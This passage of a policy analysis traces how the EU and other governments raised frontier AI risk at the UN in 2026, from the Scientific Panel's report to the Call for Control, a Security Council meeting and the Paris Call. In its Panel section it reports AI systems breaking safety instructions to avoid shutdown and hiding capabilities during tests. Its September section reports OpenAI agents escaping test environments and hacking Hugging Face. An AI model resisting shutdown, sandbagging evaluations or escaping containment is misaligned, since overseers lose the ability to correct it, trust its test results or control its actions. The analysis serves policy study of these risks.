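Cybersecurity and malicious use overlap with the Code of Practice, and a brief on non-state actors would naturally cover terrorists who seek help with a biological weapon. Loss of control, which is also in the Code, is not among the EU's nine subjects, though a brief on recent developments could include it. Lack of room is a poor explanation for the omission, since the EU also asked for the benefits of AI to feature in the other briefs too.

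### The Panel's preliminary report

The Panel published its first findings on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Ten of its 40 members come from EU countries, though they serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the Panel's mandate as assessing the "state, risks and capabilities of AI". Governments had removed the word "capabilities" from the draft resolution in May 2025. The report restores the word and makes general-purpose models its main topic.

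They found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and growing evidence that some agents already violate them. In laboratory tests, systems had broken safety instructions so that they would not be shut down. The best models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested. Such a model could hide a dangerous skill, on a person's instructions or on its own initiative, and the test would then give false reassurance.

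In the section on agents, the members put loss of control first. They wrote that the risk grows as people give these systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't reliably catch a model that hides its abilities or intentions. They also noted that developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make control even harder. They doubted that human review is much of a safeguard by itself, because having a person check the end of a process, or even every step, doesn't automatically improve the result.

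They also found that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but that the companies set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verified them. Government experts mostly saw the test results that companies chose to share. A table in the report rates developers' ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and "almost none" for models that anyone can download.

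The evidence was strongest on cyberattacks. Within weeks of testing, Anthropic's Mythos and similar models had found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had survived for 27 years in a system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The developers limited access to the models because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. The members were more careful about biological weapons, writing that AI is lowering the expertise needed but that the extent of the danger remains "poorly understood".

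The United Nations warned in its announcement of the report that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. Bengio added that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users".

Most of the report covers other matters, such as neglected languages, jobs, disinformation and child safety, but the answer to the first two questions of the test is clearly yes. The third question is harder to apply because the Panel may not prescribe policy, though its members did say that the world lacks independent testing and better incident reporting. The Panel, a UN body, had now described the systemic-risk concern in writing in more detail than any government had at the UN.

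The Panel's members showed little awareness of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. When they discussed incident reporting, they noted that providers of "high-risk AI systems" on the EU market "will have to report serious AI incidents", but didn't mention Article 55, which already placed a similar duty on the makers of the most advanced models. The scientists might have overlooked Article 55 even if EU speakers had raised it, but EU speakers had never done so in their published statements on the Panel.

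The Panel's members planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, with others to follow as needed. The first two were on the EU's list, though many others wanted them as well. None of the planned briefs concerned loss of control, but the Panel said in the report that it was ready to take on new tasks from member states, so a government could request a deeper study of the subject.

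### Viola's statement in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The EU chose Roberto Viola, rather than a career diplomat, to speak for it. Viola runs the Commission department for digital policy, which includes the AI Office. Few people knew the rules for models with systemic risk better, and the Commission would gain the power to enforce them less than four weeks later.

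The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) gives his full text. Early on he told the delegates that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago". This was apparently the first joint EU statement on the Panel or the Dialogue to mention frontier AI. He had just warned against a race in which countries pursue technical advances regardless of the consequences, so a passage on the dangers of such capabilities would have followed naturally.

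He went on to opportunities instead. His examples were new proteins, new uses for existing drugs and digital models of the human body, and he then described Europe's investments in computing centres and its hopes for industrial AI and robotics. Only after that did he turn to "considerable societal risks":

- people can use AI to manipulate, exploit and harm children;
- attackers can use it to probe power grids for weaknesses;
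- it consumes more and more energy and water;
- the AI boom creates financial risks and geopolitical pressure;
- generative AI threatens to replace the artists and journalists on whose work it depends, without adequate pay.

Only the remark about power grids overlaps with the hazards that companies must assess under the Code of Practice. In that remark, Viola spoke of AI in general and did not connect the danger to the frontier models he had mentioned earlier. Most of the other harms come from how people use or sell fairly ordinary AI, and would remain if the most advanced models stopped improving. The other harms are serious, and some are much better documented than loss of control.

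Viola returned to frontier AI in one sentence near the end, saying that recent developments had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". He didn't specify the developments, but he probably meant the models that find software flaws. His remark is faintly similar to von der Leyen's proposal at Bletchley for incident reports and alerts, but he didn't say who should share information, with whom, or after what kind of event.

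He described the AI Act to the UN as "uniform risk-based AI rules" and said EU law "only intervenes where the risk is too high or unacceptable". Like the EU's speakers in 2024, he was describing the part of the Act that ranks uses of AI. He did not mention the systemic-risk rules, which his department was about to enforce.

He also praised the Panel's preliminary findings as "an important contribution", but didn't name any of them. He could have quoted the scientists on agents that break their instructions, which would have let the EU raise the concern by citing the UN instead of having to argue for it.

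Other speakers in Geneva were more specific. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* includes an automatic transcript of the second day's session on safety. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, recalled that Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. Costa Rica's representative, who chaired the session with Finlay, proposed work on compatible incident reporting and on testing in many languages before the next Dialogue. She also wanted a dependable way to withdraw an AI agent's permissions. These proposals came from Costa Rica, although Europe already had legal duties on testing and incident reporting.

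In the safety session, which lasted almost three hours, EU participants may have gone further than Viola's speech did. The EU official on the session's first panel was Leonardo Cervera Navas of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. His presence again put privacy and rights at the front of the European contribution.

The European Union's own account of the week, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), reproduces Viola's paragraphs on children, power grids, energy and creative work almost word for word but omits both sentences on frontier AI. It presents the AI Office as a promoter of "innovation and trustworthy AI solutions" and does not mention its role supervising the most powerful models.

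### Whether these statements carry the concern

On 20 July, two weeks after Geneva, the European Union spoke in New York at the first session of the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity between states. In a long joint statement, mostly about hostile governments and the groups that work for them, the EU warned that attackers were using "new AI models" to exploit software flaws almost as soon as anyone discovered them. This linked advanced AI directly to a danger on the Code of Practice's list, and came closer to naming a frontier hazard than EU diplomats had in Geneva.

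| Joint EU statement | Model | Hazard | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 April, on the Dialogue's aims | No | No | No |
| 14 May, on its themes | Agentic AI only | "Systemic and universal risks", unexplained; control of agents | Independent checks, but for "high-risk AI systems" |
| 19 June, to the Panel | Language models and AGI, to ask for wider coverage | Cybersecurity and malicious use, as subjects for briefs | No |
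| 6–7 July, at the Dialogue | Yes, frontier AI | Attacks on power grids, by AI in general | No; one sentence on sharing information |
| 20 July, on cybersecurity | "New AI models" | Yes, cyberattacks | No |

One argument in defence of the EU's record is that its statements changed a fair amount in four months. Joint statements seldom change quickly, since 27 governments have to agree on them. In April the EU's diplomats said nothing about advanced models. They then asked for independent checks, raised the control of agents and sought a faster alternative to the yearly report. By July they had named frontier AI, called for cross-border preparedness and warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

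The defender could also argue that the Panel was a better channel than a speech. The EU backed it in February over American objections and repeatedly insisted on its independence. The Panel's scientists then wrote plainly about loss of control, and no government could dismiss their findings as a European attempt to export the AI Act. If EU officials expected this, they may have been wise to support the Panel and not speak about the risks themselves. But nothing in their statements shows that they expected it. They praised the Panel in the same terms before and after it published, and the briefs they listed for it would have had it work mostly on other subjects.

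The main evidence against is that no speaker named an advanced model, a severe danger from it and something its developer must do, all in the same statement. Barbotte asked for independent evaluation, but not of the most capable tier of models. Viola named frontier AI but presented it chiefly as an opportunity. The warning in the cyber forum was about attackers and did not cover what developers should test before release. None of the five speakers mentioned that the EU has binding rules for the most capable models, which had been in force for eight months at the time of the first speech and almost a year by the last.

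Of the dangers in the Code, loss of control received the least attention from the EU, although it depends most on advanced capabilities and the Panel's scientists gave it a prominent place. The EU's statements refer to it with a single word, "control", in a paragraph about building institutions. The EU was more willing to discuss cyberattacks, perhaps because its diplomats had worked on the subject at the UN for years and had recent examples to cite.

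The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. The EU's 2026 statements did include the concern, but in fragments that only someone who already knew the AI Act could put together. Ignorance can't be the reason, at least in Geneva, given who was speaking. The topic wasn't off limits at the UN either, since the Secretary-General had raised common standards for frontier systems at the same meeting. French-led talks among advanced economies that summer covered sharing information about AI incidents as well as child safety, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

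### The co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue could not adopt a negotiated text, so its only formal product was a summary by López and Tammsaar. The abstract in the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw views converging: AI could help development if countries build real capacity as well as gain access; deep divides persist in computing power, data and skills; human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout the life of an AI system; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

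The co-chairs did not include frontier risk among the four subjects on which governments were coming together, and the EU's contribution gave them little basis for doing so. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes the longer document in much the same way and doesn't mention frontier risk either. The full text may still record what Guterres said about frontier systems.

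The abstract includes several of the EU's other priorities, some in nearly the same words: attention to child safety and to human rights across AI's whole life cycle, a strong role for non-governmental participants, and more "coherence" among existing initiatives. EU diplomats had asked for all of these in April. The points the EU repeated most often did appear in the summary, but many other governments use the same language, so this doesn't prove that the co-chairs took it from the EU.

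In the French part of her May speech, Barbotte had also asked the co-chairs to include a structured analysis of where international rules are missing or inadequate, and to propose an agenda for work before the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Neither the abstract nor CADE's account mentions such an analysis, which would have been a natural place to point out that no UN agreement covers the testing of frontier models.

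## September to December 2026: European leaders take up frontier risk

In July 2026, the month of the first Global Dialogue, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's Scientific Panel described the episode in detail in a September brief on misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue something their developers or users did not intend. Two months earlier, the Panel had not planned any brief on loss of control.

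Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed AI's new prominence at that month's General Assembly to such incidents and to warnings from company insiders. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in the annual debate raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Secretary-General António Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

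One of the insiders was Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic and had warned on X about the speed of development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had begun contacting other leaders about it. Støre said that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products.

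Five days later, at UN headquarters, Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Guterres welcomed it, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Norway isn't in the EU, but Finland is, and the President of the European Commission was among the first to sign.

### The Call for Control beside Article 55

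In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders warn that the rapid development of frontier models poses "serious risks to safety and security" if it is not properly managed. They cite capable systems that recently bypassed test safeguards, exploited security flaws and entered real computer systems without permission. They don't name a company, but the attack on Hugging Face fits the description.

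The Call meets all three criteria. The hazard is the least explicit of them, because the leaders mention neither weapons nor catastrophe. But they are plainly writing about loss of control, since they describe systems that evade safeguards and insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". No AI summit text had met all three since the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024.

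The leaders make one request to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to UN member states. All three requests overlap with the AI Act.

| | AI Act | Call for Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | The developer must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing | Mandatory tests before release, and independent evaluators with enough access |
| Serious incidents | The developer must report them to the AI Office | Governments and regional organisations should share reports |
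| Thresholds | Training above 10^25 operations brings a model into the strictest tier | An international institution could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold |
| Protecting models from cyberattack | Required | Not mentioned |
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | None |

The leaders' demands on testing go beyond Article 55 of the Act, which leaves the initial evaluation to the company. In the joint EU statement of May, Daphné Barbotte asked for outside checks on "high-risk AI systems", and the Call applies a similar idea to frontier models.

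The word "mandatory" is a little puzzling in a request to companies, because one company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. Only a law can do that, and the EU already has one, the AI Act. The leaders could have cited it as proof that such a law is possible, but they mention only unnamed "recently launched initiatives".

Testing before release would also not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped from test environments. Developers have to contain models while they build and test them. The leaders' request for "transparent safety protocols" could include containment, but they don't say so.

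Their second request, for shared incident reporting, would extend Article 55, which obliges developers to report incidents to the AI Office. Shared reporting would inform governments outside Europe, which may otherwise never hear of these incidents. The EU would have more to contribute than most because it already requires such reports. Ursula von der Leyen proposed something similar at Bletchley in 2023.

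Only the third request involves the UN. The leaders ask its member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds. Agreeing to explore this would commit nobody to much. The leaders don't define any threshold, although ministers in Seoul had promised proposals on thresholds by early 2025.

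Still, von der Leyen had now signed a request that UN members consider giving an institution powers over frontier AI. In her speeches of September and November 2023, she had not said whether the international bodies she wanted should belong to the UN. But she could not vote for a new institution in the General Assembly, where only member governments have a vote.

The Call also differs from joint EU statements in not mentioning human rights, which EU diplomats put near the top of almost everything they say about AI at the UN. A text agreed by all 27 member states would almost certainly have had a paragraph on rights. The leaders ask only that people develop and use AI in line with international law, and that new safeguards do not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

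### Eight governments and the President of the Commission

The first published list has 22 names. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) describes them as 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are fewer countries than leaders because von der Leyen represents no country and Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

Eight of the countries belong to the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other twelve include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

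The Dutch government also published the Call a day later, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. Another government may have joined overnight, or somebody may have counted the 21 national leaders on the original list as 21 countries. The Call remained open to leaders of other countries, so any total is valid only for its date.

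France was not among the signatories at the launch, and Stanciuc still listed it as absent on 22 September, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* found France's absence striking given the German, Spanish, Dutch and Irish signatures, but warned against reading it as opposition to the Call's principles. The French minister for AI had not commented. France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same risks.

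Italy, Poland and Sweden are also missing from the first list. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding duties for general-purpose models in late 2023. Of the three, only Germany, now under a different chancellor, signed this request for mandatory testing.

The Nordic signatures are more surprising. In February 2025, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden jointly insisted that the Global Dialogue should not lead to negotiated outcomes. Nineteen months later, the leaders of all but Sweden asked UN members to explore a new institution, which states would have to negotiate. The events of the summer seem to have changed their view of what governments needed to do, though the leaders may instead have wanted to keep the Dialogue informal and negotiate elsewhere.

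Leaders from eight of the 27 member states signed the Call, as did von der Leyen under her own title. Neither the EU as such nor António Costa, the President of the European Council, is listed as a signatory, so the Call is not a joint EU statement.

Von der Leyen's signature on the Call shows her own position. It is also good evidence of the Commission's direction, since the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models in the EU, but it would not bind a Polish or Italian diplomat at the UN. At Bletchley, by contrast, the EU had signed in its own name, on behalf of all 27 governments.

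### The Security Council on 23 September

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to convene ministers two days after the launch of the Call. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including possible loss of human control. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) calls the meeting unprecedented when introducing the French foreign minister's later account of it. In the Council's debate on AI a year earlier, European leaders had talked mostly about war and disinformation.

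French diplomats had to explain why the subject belonged in the Security Council, which deals with threats to peace. They argued that AI makes it easier to gain dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) in computing, biology and chemistry. This argument covers two of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, weapons and cyber offence, and fits the Council's existing work on weapons of mass destruction under Resolution 1540.

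The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. He said that AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026). He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

That was bolder than anything in the joint EU statements on the Dialogue earlier in the year. It was also a marked change for France, whose AI summit in February 2025 had produced the first summit text without frontier-risk language. But Barrot was speaking as France's minister and the Security Council's president, and France doesn't need anyone's permission to use its permanent seat.

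The United States rejected the direction he proposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts the American rejection of international controls with China's call for shared governance.

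Two other permanent members took positions in between. Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe, make companies more transparent and prepare for accidents, according to 尚 and 谭. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each state should decide on the controls for itself, so a state could support "human control" without accepting any international rules.

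The invited speakers were more specific than the governments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three major threats. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. He also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and fast, accurate incident reporting.

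Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned about biological weapons and about capabilities that might exceed developers' ability to control them. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for states to evaluate frontier models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the briefings came amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves.

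Several of these requests resembled existing EU rules. Two company heads were asking the Security Council for international versions of duties that their companies already had under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. This gave an EU speaker a very good opportunity to explain how the European rules work.

Press accounts of the meeting do not make clear whether the EU itself spoke. 尚 and 谭 give the positions of the five permanent members and mention no EU representative, but their article does not list every speaker. Denmark, Greece and Latvia also had seats on the Council, and the leaders of Denmark and Latvia had signed the Call two days earlier. Costa addressed the Council on the same day, but in a meeting about Ukraine, according to the European Council's record of his speech (Costa 2026, *Remarks by President António Costa at the United Nations Security Council meeting*).

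The Center on International Cooperation also points to a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, despite Washington's dislike of global governance. It sees the week as progress on three tracks: coalitions of like-minded states, the two AI superpowers, and the UN's universal processes, which are still young. The Call belongs to the coalition track, although its signatories want it to lead to the UN track.

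### Costa's speech to the General Assembly

Costa also gave the EU's address to the General Assembly that week. His words are stronger evidence of common policy than von der Leyen's signature.

The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reports that he wanted AI governance to be "accountable, transparent and regulated". He said the industry "cannot be regulated by a few major global companies" and that the UN should have a "central role" in setting global standards, through the Global Digital Compact and the Global Dialogue. Going by those passages, the answer to all three questions of the test is no, because he called for rules without mentioning frontier models, the harm they might do or what a developer should have to do about it.

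Costa's worry about a few powerful companies touches on frontier risk. Bengio had told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of the three main threats, and only a handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Costa's objection to letting companies regulate themselves is also the premise of Article 55. But concentrated power is not among the four risks that the Code of Practice requires companies to always assess, and someone could share Costa's concern while thinking that loss of control is unrealistic.

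Costa's reported remarks therefore differ from the Call in subject as much as in strength. The Call's signatories were asking how to keep people in control of a model, while Costa was asking who should control the companies. A good answer to one question might help with the other, since a regulator that can't make a company disclose its records can't check its safety tests either. But a country could agree with everything Costa reportedly said without agreeing to any testing.

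Costa gave the UN's own processes a clearer role in setting standards than he had in his Security Council speech of September 2025. The European Council's summary of his week, *UN General Assembly, New York* (2026), emphasises multilateralism, international law, peace and prosperity. His speech also covered supply chains, pandemics, climate change and armed conflict, and the EU was launching a group called Partners for Multilateralism at the same time. The short passage on AI left little room for technical detail, though there was room to mention "frontier models".

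### The Paris Call of 9 November

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accountability for everyone involved in AI, and to sharing information about incidents.

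The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the same text under a slightly different name. Its key sentence calls for evaluation methods that focus on misuse in "the cyber and CBRN domains" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". That sentence covers three of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. It omits harmful manipulation, the risk closest to the disinformation that EU diplomats often discuss at the UN.

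"Systemic risks" appears twice. Rapid alerts are meant to prevent "cascading systemic risks", which sounds more like the term's use in finance. Governments also promise whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. This is closer to the AI Act's use of the term, since a developer's own employees are the most likely to notice a dangerous capability early.

The signatories do not define the phrase in either place, but the earlier sentence in the Paris Call shows which dangers they have in mind. The missing definition therefore matters less than it did in Barbotte's speech in May, which used "systemic and universal risks" without such context. The Paris Call passes all three parts of the test and is the most detailed European-led text on the subject since Bletchley.

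For their part, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown commitment covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped, and is more concrete than the Call for Control's request for tests before release. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, while preserving the benefits of open models.

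The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which a company could interpret as permission to carry on as before. The signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, but they commit only to exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the appeal for red lines in 2025, thought the Paris Call was too weak, and notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair because two companies could find the same dangerous capability in their models, reach opposite decisions about release, and both say they had kept their promises.

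The published lists of governments differ. Stanciuc counted six on 10 November: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government's list, published the same day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Stanciuc's list of companies includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which the Dutch list omits. Both include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

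On either count, only three EU governments signed: Finland, France and the Netherlands. Germany, Spain, Denmark, Ireland, Estonia and Latvia had joined the Call for Control seven weeks earlier but did not sign this text. The Paris signatories cite the Call approvingly as part of the groundwork for their own text, so France had by then endorsed the Call's general direction, though not its request for a new institution.

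The European Commission doesn't appear on either list, and the declaration gives no reason. The format may partly explain this, because the Dutch page sorts signatories into heads of state and government and companies, and the Commission is neither. The wording could also have been awkward, because developers are to comply with standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", whereas in the EU the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The Commission also had legal powers over several of the signatory companies and was questioning two of them about attacks by their AI, which might have been reason enough to avoid signing voluntary promises beside them. These are guesses, and the absence alone doesn't show that the Commission disagreed.

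The Paris Call is more detailed than the Call for Control, but it asks less of the UN. Its signatories mention the Security Council meeting as groundwork, but they want technical cooperation among themselves and through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of testing institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. They also want "early warning systems", which governments had twice removed from drafts about the UN's Scientific Panel. The Paris Call gives the Panel no role in these systems.

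### Guterres's deadline and the position of the 27

Guterres wanted a wider group to do the work. In late November he called on countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI's risks within a year, and warned that people would need international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to keep governments to the deadline. Opportunities to do so include the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and that year's UN consultations on "common understandings" about AI governance.

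An EU answer would have to reconcile positions that the EU and its members have taken at different times. Costa had just said that the UN should have a central role in setting standards, and von der Leyen and eight governments had asked UN members to explore an institution with verification powers. But in 2024 the EU had refused to support "centralized multilateral structures" for digital technology, and in 2025 three EU members opposed any negotiated outcome from the Dialogue. The EU could more easily support a framework that sets common methods for testing and reporting, and leaves enforcement to bodies like the AI Office, than a new global regulator.

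Costa returned to AI in Brussels in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026). He said AI would "redefine Europe's social model", urged a humane approach to adopting it and warned about its effects on jobs and democracy. He was speaking at a handover event for a briefing service on European Council meetings, where nobody would have expected a formal reply to Guterres, but his remarks suggest that he still thought more readily of AI's social effects than of the behaviour of the most advanced models.

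It remains unclear whether the 27 EU member states have collectively adopted the language that some of their leaders began using in September. Neither Call shows that they have, because governments joined individually. On the first published lists, nine member states had signed at least one of the two texts, and only Finland and the Netherlands had signed both. Much better evidence would be a joint statement at the UN that named frontier models, loss of control and a duty to test, or a General Assembly resolution with such wording sponsored by all 27.

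## What pressing frontier risk costs with Southern states, and whether it explains EU restraint

There is little evidence that the EU holds back on frontier AI risk at the UN to keep the support of Southern states. The 134 developing countries that negotiate through the Group of 77 (G77) hold more than two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, and they come to its talks on AI mainly for access to the technology. A European diplomat who used the EU's speaking time to discuss models that escape human control might lose their goodwill and gain nothing, which would be a good reason for restraint. But the evidence that frontier-risk language loses Southern support is thin and mostly indirect, and there is good evidence that the EU does not avoid such losses when it negotiates.

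### What Southern states ask for

The G77 makes much the same requests at each meeting, and capacity-building comes first. It wants capacity-building to go beyond isolated training courses and strengthen universities, research centres and regulators, and it wants financing to be "an integral component" of AI governance. In another statement, the G77 objects that a few countries and companies, mainly in the North, control data, infrastructure and computing power. It wants technology transfer on fair terms so that its members don't remain "mere consumers" of AI.

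The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) makes the request for control over data most sharply. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, wants states to treat training data as a sovereign resource and to share fairly in the benefits of its use. It also wants a Global Fund on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for $3 billion for such a fund, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*.

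The possible gains explain the priority. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is much smaller, a gain of about 4% over ten years under the right conditions, but most finance ministers would still want it.

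Southern governments also want a say in the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in making. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 8 April, Uruguay's delegate asked for travel support so that representatives of poorer countries could attend the Dialogue.

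Before that meeting, organisations and individuals sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The result for governments combines rich and poor countries, and "safety" may have meant child protection as often as loss of control. Still, a diplomat looking for common ground among states would start with capacity-building.

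### The questions of 19 June

The Scientific Panel's briefing to the General Assembly in June 2026 allows an unusually direct comparison of the G77 and the EU, because both questioned the same two scientists on the same morning. This table draws on UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript.

| Subject | G77's questions | EU's questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
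| Access and money | Equal access, new kinds of financing, technology transfer, intellectual property | None |
| Evidence from poorer countries | How to include regional perspectives | How to find evidence where data are scarce |
| Independence | How to avoid conflicts of interest | Conflicts of interest, outside experts, disagreements between members |
| Speed | None | Assessments between the yearly reports |
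| Use of the findings | Concrete recommendations, link to UN negotiations | How to signal that governments need to act |

The two sides' concerns overlap more than their usual speeches suggest. Both worried about who influences the Panel and whether it would be aware of conditions in poor countries, and neither asked about loss of control.

Southern governments varied more when they spoke individually. India's delegate said that risks deserve rigorous study but "should not become the sole focus" of the Panel, which should give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit. Morocco's delegate asked the Panel to explain what AI does for development "and not just the ensuing risks", and noted that only a third of Africa's population is online. Taken alone, these two statements would suggest that frontier risk is an unwelcome topic in the South.

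Other speakers took the opposite view. Algeria's delegate said many experts were warning about AI systems that are becoming "too powerful and too autonomous", built by companies driven by competition, power and profit. Kenya's delegate said independent oversight matters more as models grow more powerful, and wanted regulators and the public to be confident that the models had been tested. Uganda's delegate called the Panel a "critical global early warning system", and Indonesia's spoke of its "early warning nature", although governments had twice deleted that role from UN drafts.

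Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, used these remarks to explain loss of control to the Assembly. He said that agents have to act without constant supervision to be useful, and that science cannot yet ensure that they follow instructions. He credited the topic to Russia, whose delegate had asked about AI that helps to build its own successors, and to Indonesia, the Holy See, Algeria and France. The EU's joint statement had not prompted his explanation.

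### Southern governments disagree with one another

The differences were clearer three months later, in the week after the launch of the Call for Control. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by governments outside the West and China. It is a journalists' selection, not a systematic count, but it includes several of the largest developing countries. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) also covers Brazil.

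| Government | What its representative said in September 2026 | On the Call's first list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | Africa must help to shape the rules | Yes |
| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI deserves serious thought but must not become "gatekeeping" | No |
| Brazil | Failing to regulate AI and big technology companies would be unforgivable | No |
| India | Every nation has the right to develop its own models | No |
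| Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" | No |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents | No |

A joint position on frontier risk would have to satisfy both Brazil's president, who wants regulation, and Argentina's, who regards it as a licence for some people to limit what others create. Nigeria's statement comes closest to a flat rejection, although Vice President Kashim Shettima conceded in delivering it that people could use AI to wage war. His government had endorsed the Seoul ministers' passages on biological weapons and on models that evade oversight, so Nigeria's position has either changed or depends on who is asking and where.

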